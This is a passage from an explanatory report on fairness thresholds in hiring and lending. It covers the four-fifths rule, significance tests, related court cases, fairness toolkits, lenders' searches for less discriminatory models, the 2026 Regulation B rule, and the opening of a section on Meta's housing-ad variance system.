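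The number of applicants has a large effect on z but none on the impact ratio. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. At the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. The evidence of a disparity is stronger at the larger firm, but z there is still only 1.6. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same selection rates would give a z of 5.2.

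The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so analysts often use Fisher's exact test for them instead. Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. If the employer had drawn eight names at random from all 20 applicants, it would have picked four men and four women about 35 percent of the time. Every other split is at least as uneven as five and three, so a random draw would produce a gap at least this large about 65 percent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and analysts commonly look for one below 0.05.

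### Where the two tests disagree

The table applies both tests to five sets of results. The last two use the numbers from the loan models, as if the 1,000 people in each group had applied for jobs.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from each group | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations | Below 0.80? | More than two standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
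| 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 990 and 960 | 0.97 | 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 (first loan model) | 600 and 350 | 0.58 | 11.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 (second loan model) | 600 and 500 | 0.83 | 4.5 | No | Yes |

In the first row, the four-fifths rule flags a gap of two people. An employer that hires in small batches will often see ratios like this, in favor of either group.

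The second row has the opposite problem. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is only two percentage points. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data, a significance test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva, whom they cite, make this complaint in the subtitle of their article, *Being Big is Worse than Being Bad*. But two points among 10,000 people means 200 fewer selections, which matters to those who missed out. An employer can't judge whether 200 is too many from statistical significance alone.

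The third row passes the four-fifths rule comfortably because the employer accepts nearly everyone in both groups. But it rejects 1 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other, so people in the second group are four times as likely to be rejected. This pattern is common in background checks, drug tests and other procedures that most people pass.

Highly selective employers face the reverse, because a small gap between low hiring rates can produce a low ratio. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm that hires 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, although the gap is only 5 hires per 1,000 applicants.

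The more selective an employer is, the more applicants it takes for a ratio of 0.80 to be statistically significant. If an employer hires 60 percent of one group and 48 percent of another, the gap reaches two standard deviations with about 140 applicants per group. At 10 and 8 percent, it takes about 1,640 per group, and at 2 and 1.6 percent, about 8,840. An employer that hires one applicant in fifty may therefore need years of records to tell whether a ratio of 0.80 reflects more than chance.

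Significance tests can also disagree with each other. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-squared test and found one. Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. An employer that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, even if its process treats everyone alike.

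Because the two tests have different weaknesses, an employer can use them together. For example, it could investigate whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.80, and also whenever a gap exceeds two standard deviations and closing it would take at least 20 more selections. The first condition catches large gaps in small groups, which the employer might investigate by combining several rounds of hiring and checking again. The second catches the cases in the last four rows of the table. The figure of 20 is as arbitrary as 0.80, but the employer can set it in advance based on how many people it is willing to see lose out.

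### Where the ratio fits in a legal case

Showing a disparity is only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact case. If plaintiffs show that a particular practice causes the disparity, they have a prima facie case, and the employer must justify the practice. In the last step, plaintiffs can point to a less discriminatory alternative, but Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way.

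Courts have generally not adopted the four-fifths rule as the test for the first step. In 1988 the Supreme Court observed that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that courts had used it only as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.80 can be enough for a prima facie case, but courts have rejected low ratios when the samples were small. A ratio above 0.80 does not protect an employer, as a federal court held in *EEOC v. Schuster* in 2021.

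*Jones v. City of Boston*, a long dispute over drug tests in the city's police department, shows how the steps fit together. Over eight years, about 1.3 percent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine on a hair test, compared with about 0.3 percent of White ones. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, so under the four-fifths rule the inquiry would have ended there. But in 2014 an appeals court found that the officers had established a prima facie case, because the gap was statistically significant. Two years later the court accepted that the test was job-related, but sent the case back to determine whether the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, which was to follow up a positive hair test with a series of urine tests.

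Even the choice of comparison population can decide a case. Watkins and Chen imagine a complaint that too few women work as firefighters in Brooklyn. The city recruits from all of New York, so an analyst could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Courts have thrown out some cases because the comparison population was too broad, but in others they have accepted general population figures.

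An employer whose test results fail the four-fifths rule also can't discard them for that reason alone. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. Sixteen of 25 White candidates passed, compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and the candidates who would have won promotion sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment. A large statistical disparity did not justify the decision without strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case, either because the exam was not job-related or because the city had refused a better alternative.

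The Court did not object to employers considering fairness while they design a test. A company with a hiring model therefore has good reason to check selection rates before using the model on real applicants, when it can still change the design without taking a result away from anyone.

### How a screening aid became a definition of fairness

In 2015 *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a widely cited computer-science paper, turned the four-fifths rule into a formula, under which a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins and Chen argue that this changed the rule in several ways. The formula left out the enforcement agencies, which treated the ratio only as evidence, and applied the calculation beyond employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. It also reduced several racial and ethnic groups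 to two, and compared the minority with the majority, whereas the Guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

The last change can alter the result because an impact ratio depends on the reference group. If an employer selects 40 percent of the majority, 60 percent of one minority and 33 percent of another, the second minority's ratio is 0.83 under the 2015 definition but 0.55 under the Guidelines. The two also treat the boundary differently, so the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example, whose ratio is exactly 0.80, pass under the Guidelines but fail under the 2015 definition.

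The four-fifths threshold then spread through software: Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness toolkits as of February 2022 and found that six suggested a limit of 80 percent. One, audit-AI, called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and offered the test for all domains, without warning users that other rules might apply. Aequitas, the toolkit with the fairness tree, applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including false positive rates. The first loan model, with a ratio of 0.88, would pass the equal opportunity test under that range, though the Guidelines do not cover true positive rates.

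Microsoft's Fairlearn was the only toolkit that did not suggest a limit, and its documentation warns about moving a metric from one setting to another. People who need a number will apparently borrow one if nobody supplies it. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked for a limit in Fairlearn, found none, and taken 80 percent from IBM's toolkit instead.

Several toolkits also include a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data to raise the ratio. Watkins and Chen object that this treats the ratio as the whole problem, when a legal remedy would require finding out what caused the disparity. They also worry that companies will present a passing ratio as proof of compliance and so avoid closer scrutiny.

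Watkins and Chen have less evidence of harm than they have about the software. The open-source toolkits had more than 600,000 downloads in total, but downloads don't show how many people relied on the 0.80 limit or what they did with it. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits affect communities, and that it is hard to prove that the 2015 paper caused the limit to spread. The paper itself describes 0.8 as chosen for "notational convenience only". The legal point doesn't depend on the toolkits' effects or on how the limit spread, because a toolkit applies the label "disparate impact" to the result of one division, while a court takes several steps to reach that finding.

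### When the ratio becomes a target

A court examines decisions an employer has already made about real applicants. A developer can instead build the ratio into training by looking for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.80. Raghavan and Kim argue that this creates problems that do not arise when someone uses the ratio to investigate a disparity afterward.

First, the ratio does not measure whether the model selects the right people. A model that selected people at random would pass. More worryingly, a developer can reach 0.80 with a model that judges one group badly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each would do the job well. The model selects 50 men, 45 of them good, and 40 women, only 20 of them good. The ratio is exactly 0.80, but a well-qualified man has a 90 percent chance of selection and a well-qualified woman has a 40 percent chance. The women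 selected are also much more likely to struggle than the men, which may make managers more sceptical of the next women the model recommends.

According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often run the tests, remove inputs that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. They may be sincerely trying to avoid discrimination, but they may also be trying to keep people from establishing a prima facie case. Industrial psychologists have used selection rates to design tests for decades, but they consider them alongside other evidence and try to understand why a gap arises. Automating the search replaces much of that judgement with a fixed limit, and the developer may never see the other models it could have chosen.

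The result also depends on the test data. A model can pass on applicants from New York and fail on applicants from Atlanta, or fail in New York a few years later. A company that wants to pass can add well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to its test set, which raises that group's selection rate without changing the model. If the standard is statistical significance, the company can use a smaller test set, since small samples rarely produce significant results. Raghavan and Kim doubt that a regulator could prevent this by keeping a standard dataset, because a model that scores video interviews needs videos and one that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire.

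Even an honest developer who tunes a model to just reach 0.80 leaves no margin for chance. If the true ratio is 0.80, roughly half of real applicant pools will produce a lower ratio.

Many hiring tools produce scores, and the employer chooses a cut-off. Even if the scores favour one group, the employer may find a cut-off at which the selection rates are nearly equal. For example, a tool might pass 60 of 100 men and 57 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.95, but rank men in 18 of the top 20 places. If recruiters work down the list and stop after 20 interviews, they will meet two women. The employer should calculate the ratio where people actually drop out, which here is the interview list.

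When a tool searches a website for the ten best candidates, it's unclear who counts as an applicant. The comparison group could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. The four-fifths ratio is no easier to apply to text-generating models that summarise or compare résumés.

Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates as part of testing. They would also require companies to report, before deployment, how accurate a model is overall and for each group, and whether the same score corresponds to the same outcome across groups. Developers can measure these because their training data include outcomes, whereas an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Raghavan and Kim add that passing such an audit should not protect a company from later lawsuits, since immunity would give it a strong reason to manipulate the test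 data.

### Why a crude number can still help

The best defence of the four-fifths rule is that an employer can apply it without a statistician, a theory of fairness or any data beyond its own hiring records. A manager who sees a ratio of 0.50 knows that something needs explaining. The threshold is public, so an employer can't easily invent a more lenient standard after seeing the results. Failing the rule also had a consequence, the validation study, while most corporate fairness targets have none.

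Selection rates also don't depend on the recorded outcome, so they would show that a model chose fewer women even if it had learned from the ratings of managers who underrated women. Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim value this check on biased data. They also think the pressure to pass can be useful, because developers can often find a similarly accurate model with a smaller disparity.

The defence is persuasive when a low ratio prompts an employer to look for the cause, but less so when a high ratio leads the employer to stop looking. The original Californian drafters seem to have accepted that risk because they had no practical way to run a significance test on every employer, but a spreadsheet can now do the calculation. In a 2023 document on hiring software, the EEOC advised that the ratio should not replace a test of statistical significance. There is still a good case for using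 the ratio to measure how large a gap is, which a significance test can't do. Neither Watkins and Chen nor Raghavan and Kim measure how often a low ratio has led an employer to find and fix a fault, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### The federal retreat

The agencies that created the federal rule have been moving away from disparate impact altogether. Executive Order 14281 gave disparate-impact cases low priority in April 2025, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, also withdrew from the doctrine in August 2026.

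At a July 2026 meeting, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas cited a recent Justice Department opinion on the Guidelines and indicated that a proposal would follow, according to the law firm Seyfarth. In October the commission sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that blanket bans on people with criminal records could have a disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* dates that guidance to the Obama administration.

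It is less clear whether the four-fifths rule has been rescinded. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an article on the trade site TrustList, reports that the EEOC voted 2-1 to do this on 8 December 2026. But NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes a different 2-1 vote on the same day and does not mention the Guidelines. Employers should check the EEOC's own announcements before assuming that the rule has ended.

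The vote NPR describes ended a requirement, in force since 1966, that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Lucas argued that the reports raise constitutional concerns and may encourage employers to discriminate against people not considered minorities. She said the EEOC could still subpoena data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, thinks investigators will find it harder to decide which employers to examine. The four-fifths rule was originally meant to help with that decision.

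These annual reports describe a company's existing workforce, so they can't show an impact ratio for its applicants. To calculate one, an employer needs its own records of who applied and who was selected. Lucas told NPR that a company breaks the law if demographic data motivate its hiring decisions even in part. Measuring a gap and looking for the practice that causes it is therefore much easier to defend than choosing individual applicants to close it.

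Rescinding the Guidelines, like the executive order, would leave liability under the Civil Rights Act in place, and private plaintiffs have never needed a ratio below 0.80 to sue. Employers could even lose some reassurance, because the Guidelines said that federal agencies would generally not treat a higher ratio as evidence of adverse impact. State and local requirements would also remain, including New York City's rule that employers publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools.

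In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a disparate-impact case. Its ruling could change more than the agencies can, because its interpretation of the law will bind the judges who hear private lawsuits.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched of those lawsuits concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. He sued in 2023. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so a software company may be liable for a hiring decision even though it isn't the employer. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40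 and over could ask to join. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and that ruling did not decide whether it does.

The four-fifths rule would be of limited use here even if the Guidelines remained in effect, because they do not cover age. A significance test has a different weakness: when a system processes millions of applications, almost any gap will be statistically significant. The court may also have to decide whether to examine all of Workday's customers together or one at a time. If one employer selected 50 percent of younger applicants and 30 percent of older ones, and another with the same numbers of applicants did the reverse, the combined impact ratio would be 1.00 despite the gap at each employer.

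## Setting a threshold for lending: approval ratios, score gaps and less discriminatory models

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but lending has no official threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule in hiring. Each lender chooses its own tests and decides how large a gap requires action. Many then search for a less discriminatory alternative by comparing the model with others that could do the same job, rather than holding it to a fixed limit.

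The most detailed account of this work is *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the non-profit Upturn and other institutions. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, which companies outside lending often lack. The sample includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have described their employers too favourably.

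### How lenders test a model

A lender usually starts by rating the model's risk. Models that set approvals or interest rates get the closest attention because they affect customers directly. The fair-lending team then checks that no input is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one, and that each has a sensible connection to repaying a loan. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists, with green inputs allowed, yellow ones subject to more analysis and red ones banned.

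The riskiest models also go through a disparate-impact review. Interviewees mentioned three main measures: the impact ratio, the standardized mean difference in scores, and marginal effects, which estimate how much an applicant's chance of approval changes with group membership. Lenders look for gaps that are statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, but they disagree about what counts as large enough.

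One lender instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between the groups. This test seems far too lenient. In the running example, 40 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B would default. A model could match those averages by giving everyone in group B the same poor score, and the lender would then refuse all of them, including the 400 who would repay.

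Most lenders use BISG to infer race from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) never required the method, but its 2014 paper persuaded lenders that it was acceptable. Lenders also test less widely because regulators seem satisfied with current testing. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested credit models for race and sex, and had little interest in working out how to test for other protected characteristics.

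### Impact ratios at different cut-offs

Suppose the first loan model gives each applicant one of five scores. The lender's cut-off is 600, which produces the same selection rates as before, 60 and 35 percent. The table shows the results at other cut-offs.

| Score | Group A applicants with this score | Group B applicants with this score | Group A approved at this cut-off | Group B approved at this cut-off | Impact ratio |
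|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 150 | 50 | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 700 | 250 | 110 | 40% | 16% | 0.40 |
| 600 | 200 | 190 | 60% | 35% | 0.58 |
| 500 | 250 | 370 | 85% | 72% | 0.85 |
| 400 | 150 | 280 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The same scores produce impact ratios from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the cut-off. If the lender raised its cut-off to 700 during a recession, the ratio would fall to 0.40 without any change to the model. CRA (2023), a briefing from the consultancy Charles River Associates, therefore suggests plotting the ratio at every possible cut-off, especially when a lender uses one score for several decisions.

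A higher ratio doesn't always mean more loans for the disadvantaged group. If another model approved 800 people in group A and 440 in group B, the ratio would fall from 0.58 to 0.55, but group B would get 90 more loans. Consultants check for this with a swap analysis, which compares the people each model would approve.

### The gap in average scores

The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares the groups' scores without using a cut-off:

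SMD = (average score in group A − average score in group B) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. For two groups of equal size, the pooled figure is:

pooled standard deviation = √[(s_A² + s_B²) / 2]

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations within each group. Group A's average score is 600 and its standard deviation is about 130. Group B's are 528 and 113. The pooled standard deviation is about 122, so the SMD is 72 / 122, or 0.59 standard deviations.

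Dividing by the standard deviation lets a lender compare models that use different scales. The SMD also works for interest rates, where the lender gives each borrower a number instead of a yes or no. But it can miss a disparity in approvals. If everyone in one group scores 600, while half of another group scores 500 and half scores 700, the averages are equal and the SMD is zero. With a cut-off of 600, the lender would approve all of the first group and only half of the second.

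### Where the numbers come from

CRA reports that some practitioners look more closely at a model when its SMD exceeds 0.3 or its impact ratio falls below 0.80 or 0.90. It adds that financial regulators have set no such figures. Black and colleagues report how much accuracy some lenders will give up for a smaller disparity, but they do not give numerical triggers for either measure.

| What the lender measures | Figure | Origin |
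|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Below 0.80 | The hiring guideline, which some practitioners apply to lending |
| Impact ratio | Below 0.90 | Practitioners' convention, as reported by consultants |
| SMD | Above 0.3 | Practitioners' convention, as reported by consultants |
| Accuracy given up for a smaller disparity | 1 to 2 percent | Some lenders' own practice |
| Accuracy given up for a smaller disparity | None | Other lenders' own practice |

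None of these figures comes from lending law, and the two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread and an SMD of exactly 0.3. If the lender approves 90 percent of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is about 0.93 and the model passes both versions of the ratio test. If it approves 50 percent, the ratio is 0.76, and at 10 percent it is 0.57. If a lender uses only one of the two measures, its choice may therefore determine whether the model passes.

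Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, since information about creditworthiness is usually available. This is a narrower comparison than either measure provides. Among applicants who would repay, the first loan model's ratio is 0.88, which would pass a threshold of 0.80 but fail one of 0.90. The ratio for all applicants fails both.

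A real lender doesn't know who would repay, so analysts compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories. The choice of characteristics can decide the result. If the model uses only income and debts, applicants who match on both will always get the same score, so the comparison will show no disparity. But one of those inputs may cause the disparity, so a lender should not treat an input as a legitimate qualification just because the model uses it.

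CRA also advises comparing default rates between groups at the same score. If group B defaults more often than group A at every score, the model underestimates group B's risk, even if group B's impact ratio is below 0.80. This comparison helps determine whether a gap is justified, but it doesn't show that the lender needed this particular model.

Some interviewees wanted the CFPB to set a numerical threshold. One engineer said prescriptive guidance would make the job easier. A fixed number would have helped fair-lending teams in arguments with their colleagues, but the lack of one left some lenders free to try better methods.

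### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict repayment about equally well, and some produce smaller disparities than others. The simplest way to look for a less discriminatory model is drop-one analysis. The team removes one input, retrains the model, records the change in accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and removes the next. Most interviewees named this as their lender's main method, although several thought it no longer worked for complex models. When many inputs carry similar information, removing one may change very little because the model can rely on the others.

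A few lenders search more widely, training thousands of models with different inputs and settings and plotting each model's accuracy against its disparity. They can drop any model that another beats on both measures. The lender then decides how much accuracy it will give up and picks the model with the smallest disparity within that limit. The table shows a few invented candidates for the loan example. Accuracy is the share of all 2,000 decisions that are correct.

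| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loan model | 78.5% | 600 | 350 | 0.58 |
| Candidate P | 78.4% | 600 | 384 | 0.64 |
| Candidate Q | 77.6% | 590 | 413 | 0.70 |
| Candidate R | 77.2% | 610 | 403 | 0.66 |
| Candidate S | 76.8% | 580 | 429 | 0.74 |
| Second loan model | 75.0% | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |

The lender can rule out candidate R because Q is more accurate and has a smaller disparity. If the lender won't give up any accuracy, it keeps the first loan model. If it will give up to one percentage point, it chooses Q, and if it will give up to two, it chooses S.

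Under a fixed minimum ratio of 0.80, only the second loan model would pass. That model is 3.5 points less accurate and might need a separate cut-off for each group, which could be disparate treatment. Comparing the models instead lets the lender use Q despite its ratio of 0.70. The comparison can also be stricter than a fixed minimum. If the lender's current model had a ratio of 0.85 and an equally accurate one had a ratio of 0.95, a minimum of 0.80 would give the lender no reason to switch.

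The comparison still needs a threshold, but it now applies to lost accuracy. A tolerance of zero is hard to defend with samples of this size. Candidate P makes only two more mistakes than the first loan model in 2,000 decisions, and it could easily make fewer on a new sample. Even so, Black and colleagues heard from regulators and consultants that some lenders reject any measurable loss. One specialist had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in their accuracy measure was meaningful.

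Another interviewee noted that some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent as conditions change before they retrain it, yet won't accept a smaller loss to reduce a disparity. This is a good argument for a wider tolerance, although the two losses aren't quite the same. Lenders tolerate the gradual decline because retraining costs money, whereas a new model chosen to reduce a disparity would be less accurate from the first day.

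Searching thousands of models also increases the risk of picking one that looks good by chance, so the team should test its choice on applicants it didn't use in the search. It should record the tolerance before seeing the results, and afterwards record which models it tried and why it chose the one it did.

### Using race and sex in the search

Many lenders worry that using information about applicants' race and sex while building a model could count as disparate treatment, so they keep that information from the developers. A separate team tests the model for bias and may not be allowed to share the results. One engineer described developers who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

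Some lenders have loosened this separation. One gives its developers a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity, but limits how often they can use it, because after 150 attempts a developer might have learned enough to build the demographic information into the model indirectly. Others use demographic data only to choose among models they have already trained. Lawyers at one lender accepted this approach because it kept the data at arm's length from the model.

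### Who decides when a model fails

Failing a disparate-impact test does not automatically block a model. The fair-lending team advises business executives, who decide whether the legal risk is worth taking. One lawyer did not think banks were expected to make "financial decisions that are money losers". If the lender wants to use the model anyway, staff often prepare a memo for regulators that describes the model's inputs, performance and test results, and explains why the lender adopted or rejected any alternative.

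The memo can record a serious search or substitute for one. An interviewee who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching. One lawyer's bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data at all, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

Lenders did more mainly because they might be examined. Regulators such as the CFPB have been able to inspect lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. One bank's lawyer said that the bank searched for alternatives and documented the results more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to prepare for a lawsuit, and that it wouldn't even review its models without the legal risk. These are interviewees' explanations of their own behaviour, so they don't measure how much examinations reduced disparities, but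 they do suggest that a threshold would have achieved less without examinations.

### Upstart and Earnest

The lender Upstart uses machine learning and information about applicants' education to assess loans. In 2017 the CFPB gave it a no-action letter, which stated that the agency did not intend to take enforcement action over its model. In return, Upstart agreed to report on its applications, approvals and effect on people who had struggled to get credit. Kumar and colleagues describe objections from Democratic senators, who feared that educational data would disadvantage minorities. Advocacy groups also complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate Upstart's own fairness analysis.

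Upstart later agreed with two advocacy organisations to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. By the end, it and Upstart had reached an impasse over whether an alternative with a smaller disparity performed well enough to replace the existing model. Such a disagreement is hard to resolve with more testing. For example, two parties could accept that Candidate Q is 0.9 points less accurate and raises the impact ratio from 0.58 to 0.70, and still disagree about whether it serves the lender's purpose "about as well".

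In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans had also used the average default rate at each applicant's former college or university. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. Earnest denied the allegations.

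A school's default rate may well help predict repayment, but using it means judging applicants partly by what their former classmates did. The settlement bars Earnest from using that rate or school rank in its models. It also requires the company to test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models and test results, and report to the attorney general for several years. The settlement sets no minimum impact ratio, maximum SMD or accuracy tolerance, so Earnest decides what counts as a failure, subject to the attorney general's review.

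### The case for comparing accuracy instead

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that regulators and courts have concentrated on the wrong disparity. Impact ratios and SMDs compare outcomes, but a lender can also harm a group by predicting its repayment less accurately than other groups', which the paper calls differential validity.

The problem often starts with missing data. Credit reports tend to contain less information about groups that have had less access to credit, and traditional scores may leave out rent and utility payments. A reliable borrower with a thin credit file can then look much like an unreliable one, so the lender refuses people who would have repaid and approves others who fall into debt. Lowering the cut-off would raise the group's approval rate, but the lender still couldn't tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Caro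 and colleagues also think the focus on outcomes has discouraged lenders from trying machine learning and new kinds of data that might help.

The running example shows how far the two approaches can diverge. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, one accuracy measure that lenders use, is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of good borrowers who pass and the share of defaulters who pass. At the first loan model's cut-off, this gap is 50 points in group A and 58 in group B, so by that measure the model is more accurate for group B, even though its impact ratio is 0.58. But it refuses a larger share of group B's good borrowers, so a lender that adopted Caro and colleagues' approach would have to specify which kind of accuracy it meant.

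Practitioners could reply that they already check accuracy. CRA lists it among the usual tests, but mainly as a way to find out whether a gap in outcomes has a legitimate explanation, whereas Caro and colleagues want unequal accuracy to count as a disparity in its own right. A stronger reply is that measuring accuracy, unlike comparing approval rates, requires repayment records, which may be biased and don't cover the people a lender refused. Caro and colleagues leave the measurement of loan outcomes, and conflicts between disparity measures, for future work.

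Their argument is a convincing reason to also consider accuracy by group when searching for alternative models, but a less convincing one to stop measuring approvals. A lender could predict default equally well in both groups and still use an unnecessarily harsh model.

### Disparate impact under Regulation B

The CFPB has removed one of the main legal reasons for these tests. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted that language and stated that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its examinations and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

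The legal dispute is largely about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under laws that refer to the consequences of an action as well as the intent behind it. The CFPB argues that the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, has no such wording. It also fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider those characteristics when they set policy.

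Opponents reply that the Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact in employment. They add that the Act lets courts consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. According to a 1976 Senate report, courts and agencies could also look at the effects of a lender's practices. One federal appeals court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

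Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two non-profits and two companies filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The companies are BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

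The revised rule applies unless a court sets it aside, but lenders can still face disparate-impact liability on some loans. Mortgage lenders must comply with the Fair Housing Act, and many states have their own laws. New Jersey recently adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

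One commenter told the CFPB that banks' fair-lending programmes would barely change, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring cases. The interviews give some reason to doubt this, since lenders said they worried more about examiners than lawsuits. A lender that makes only car loans, in a state without its own disparate-impact law, now has much less legal reason to look for candidate Q.

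## Setting thresholds for advertising, face recognition and language models

In hiring and lending, most bias tests start with who got the job or the loan. Other systems each need their own measure because they fail in different ways. An advertising platform may show a housing ad mostly to one group, a face search may point police to the wrong person, and a language model may judge the same résumé differently when the name on it changes. The thresholds for these systems have come from very different sources.

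### Housing ads on Meta

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, but the platform's software picks which of those people see it. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its software discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads. Nearly six years earlier, ProPublica had revealed that Facebook let housing marketers exclude African Americans from their audiences. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled for $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it.

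The settlement measures the gap between the two audiences in impressions, meaning the number of times people see an ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. Its delivery share is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The settlement calls the gap the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivery share|

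Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but men receive 40 percent of an ad's impressions and women receive 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

VRS closes gaps by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. If a housing ad is reaching too few men, VRS can raise the ad's bid for users when showing them the ad would probably narrow the gap, and lower it for others.

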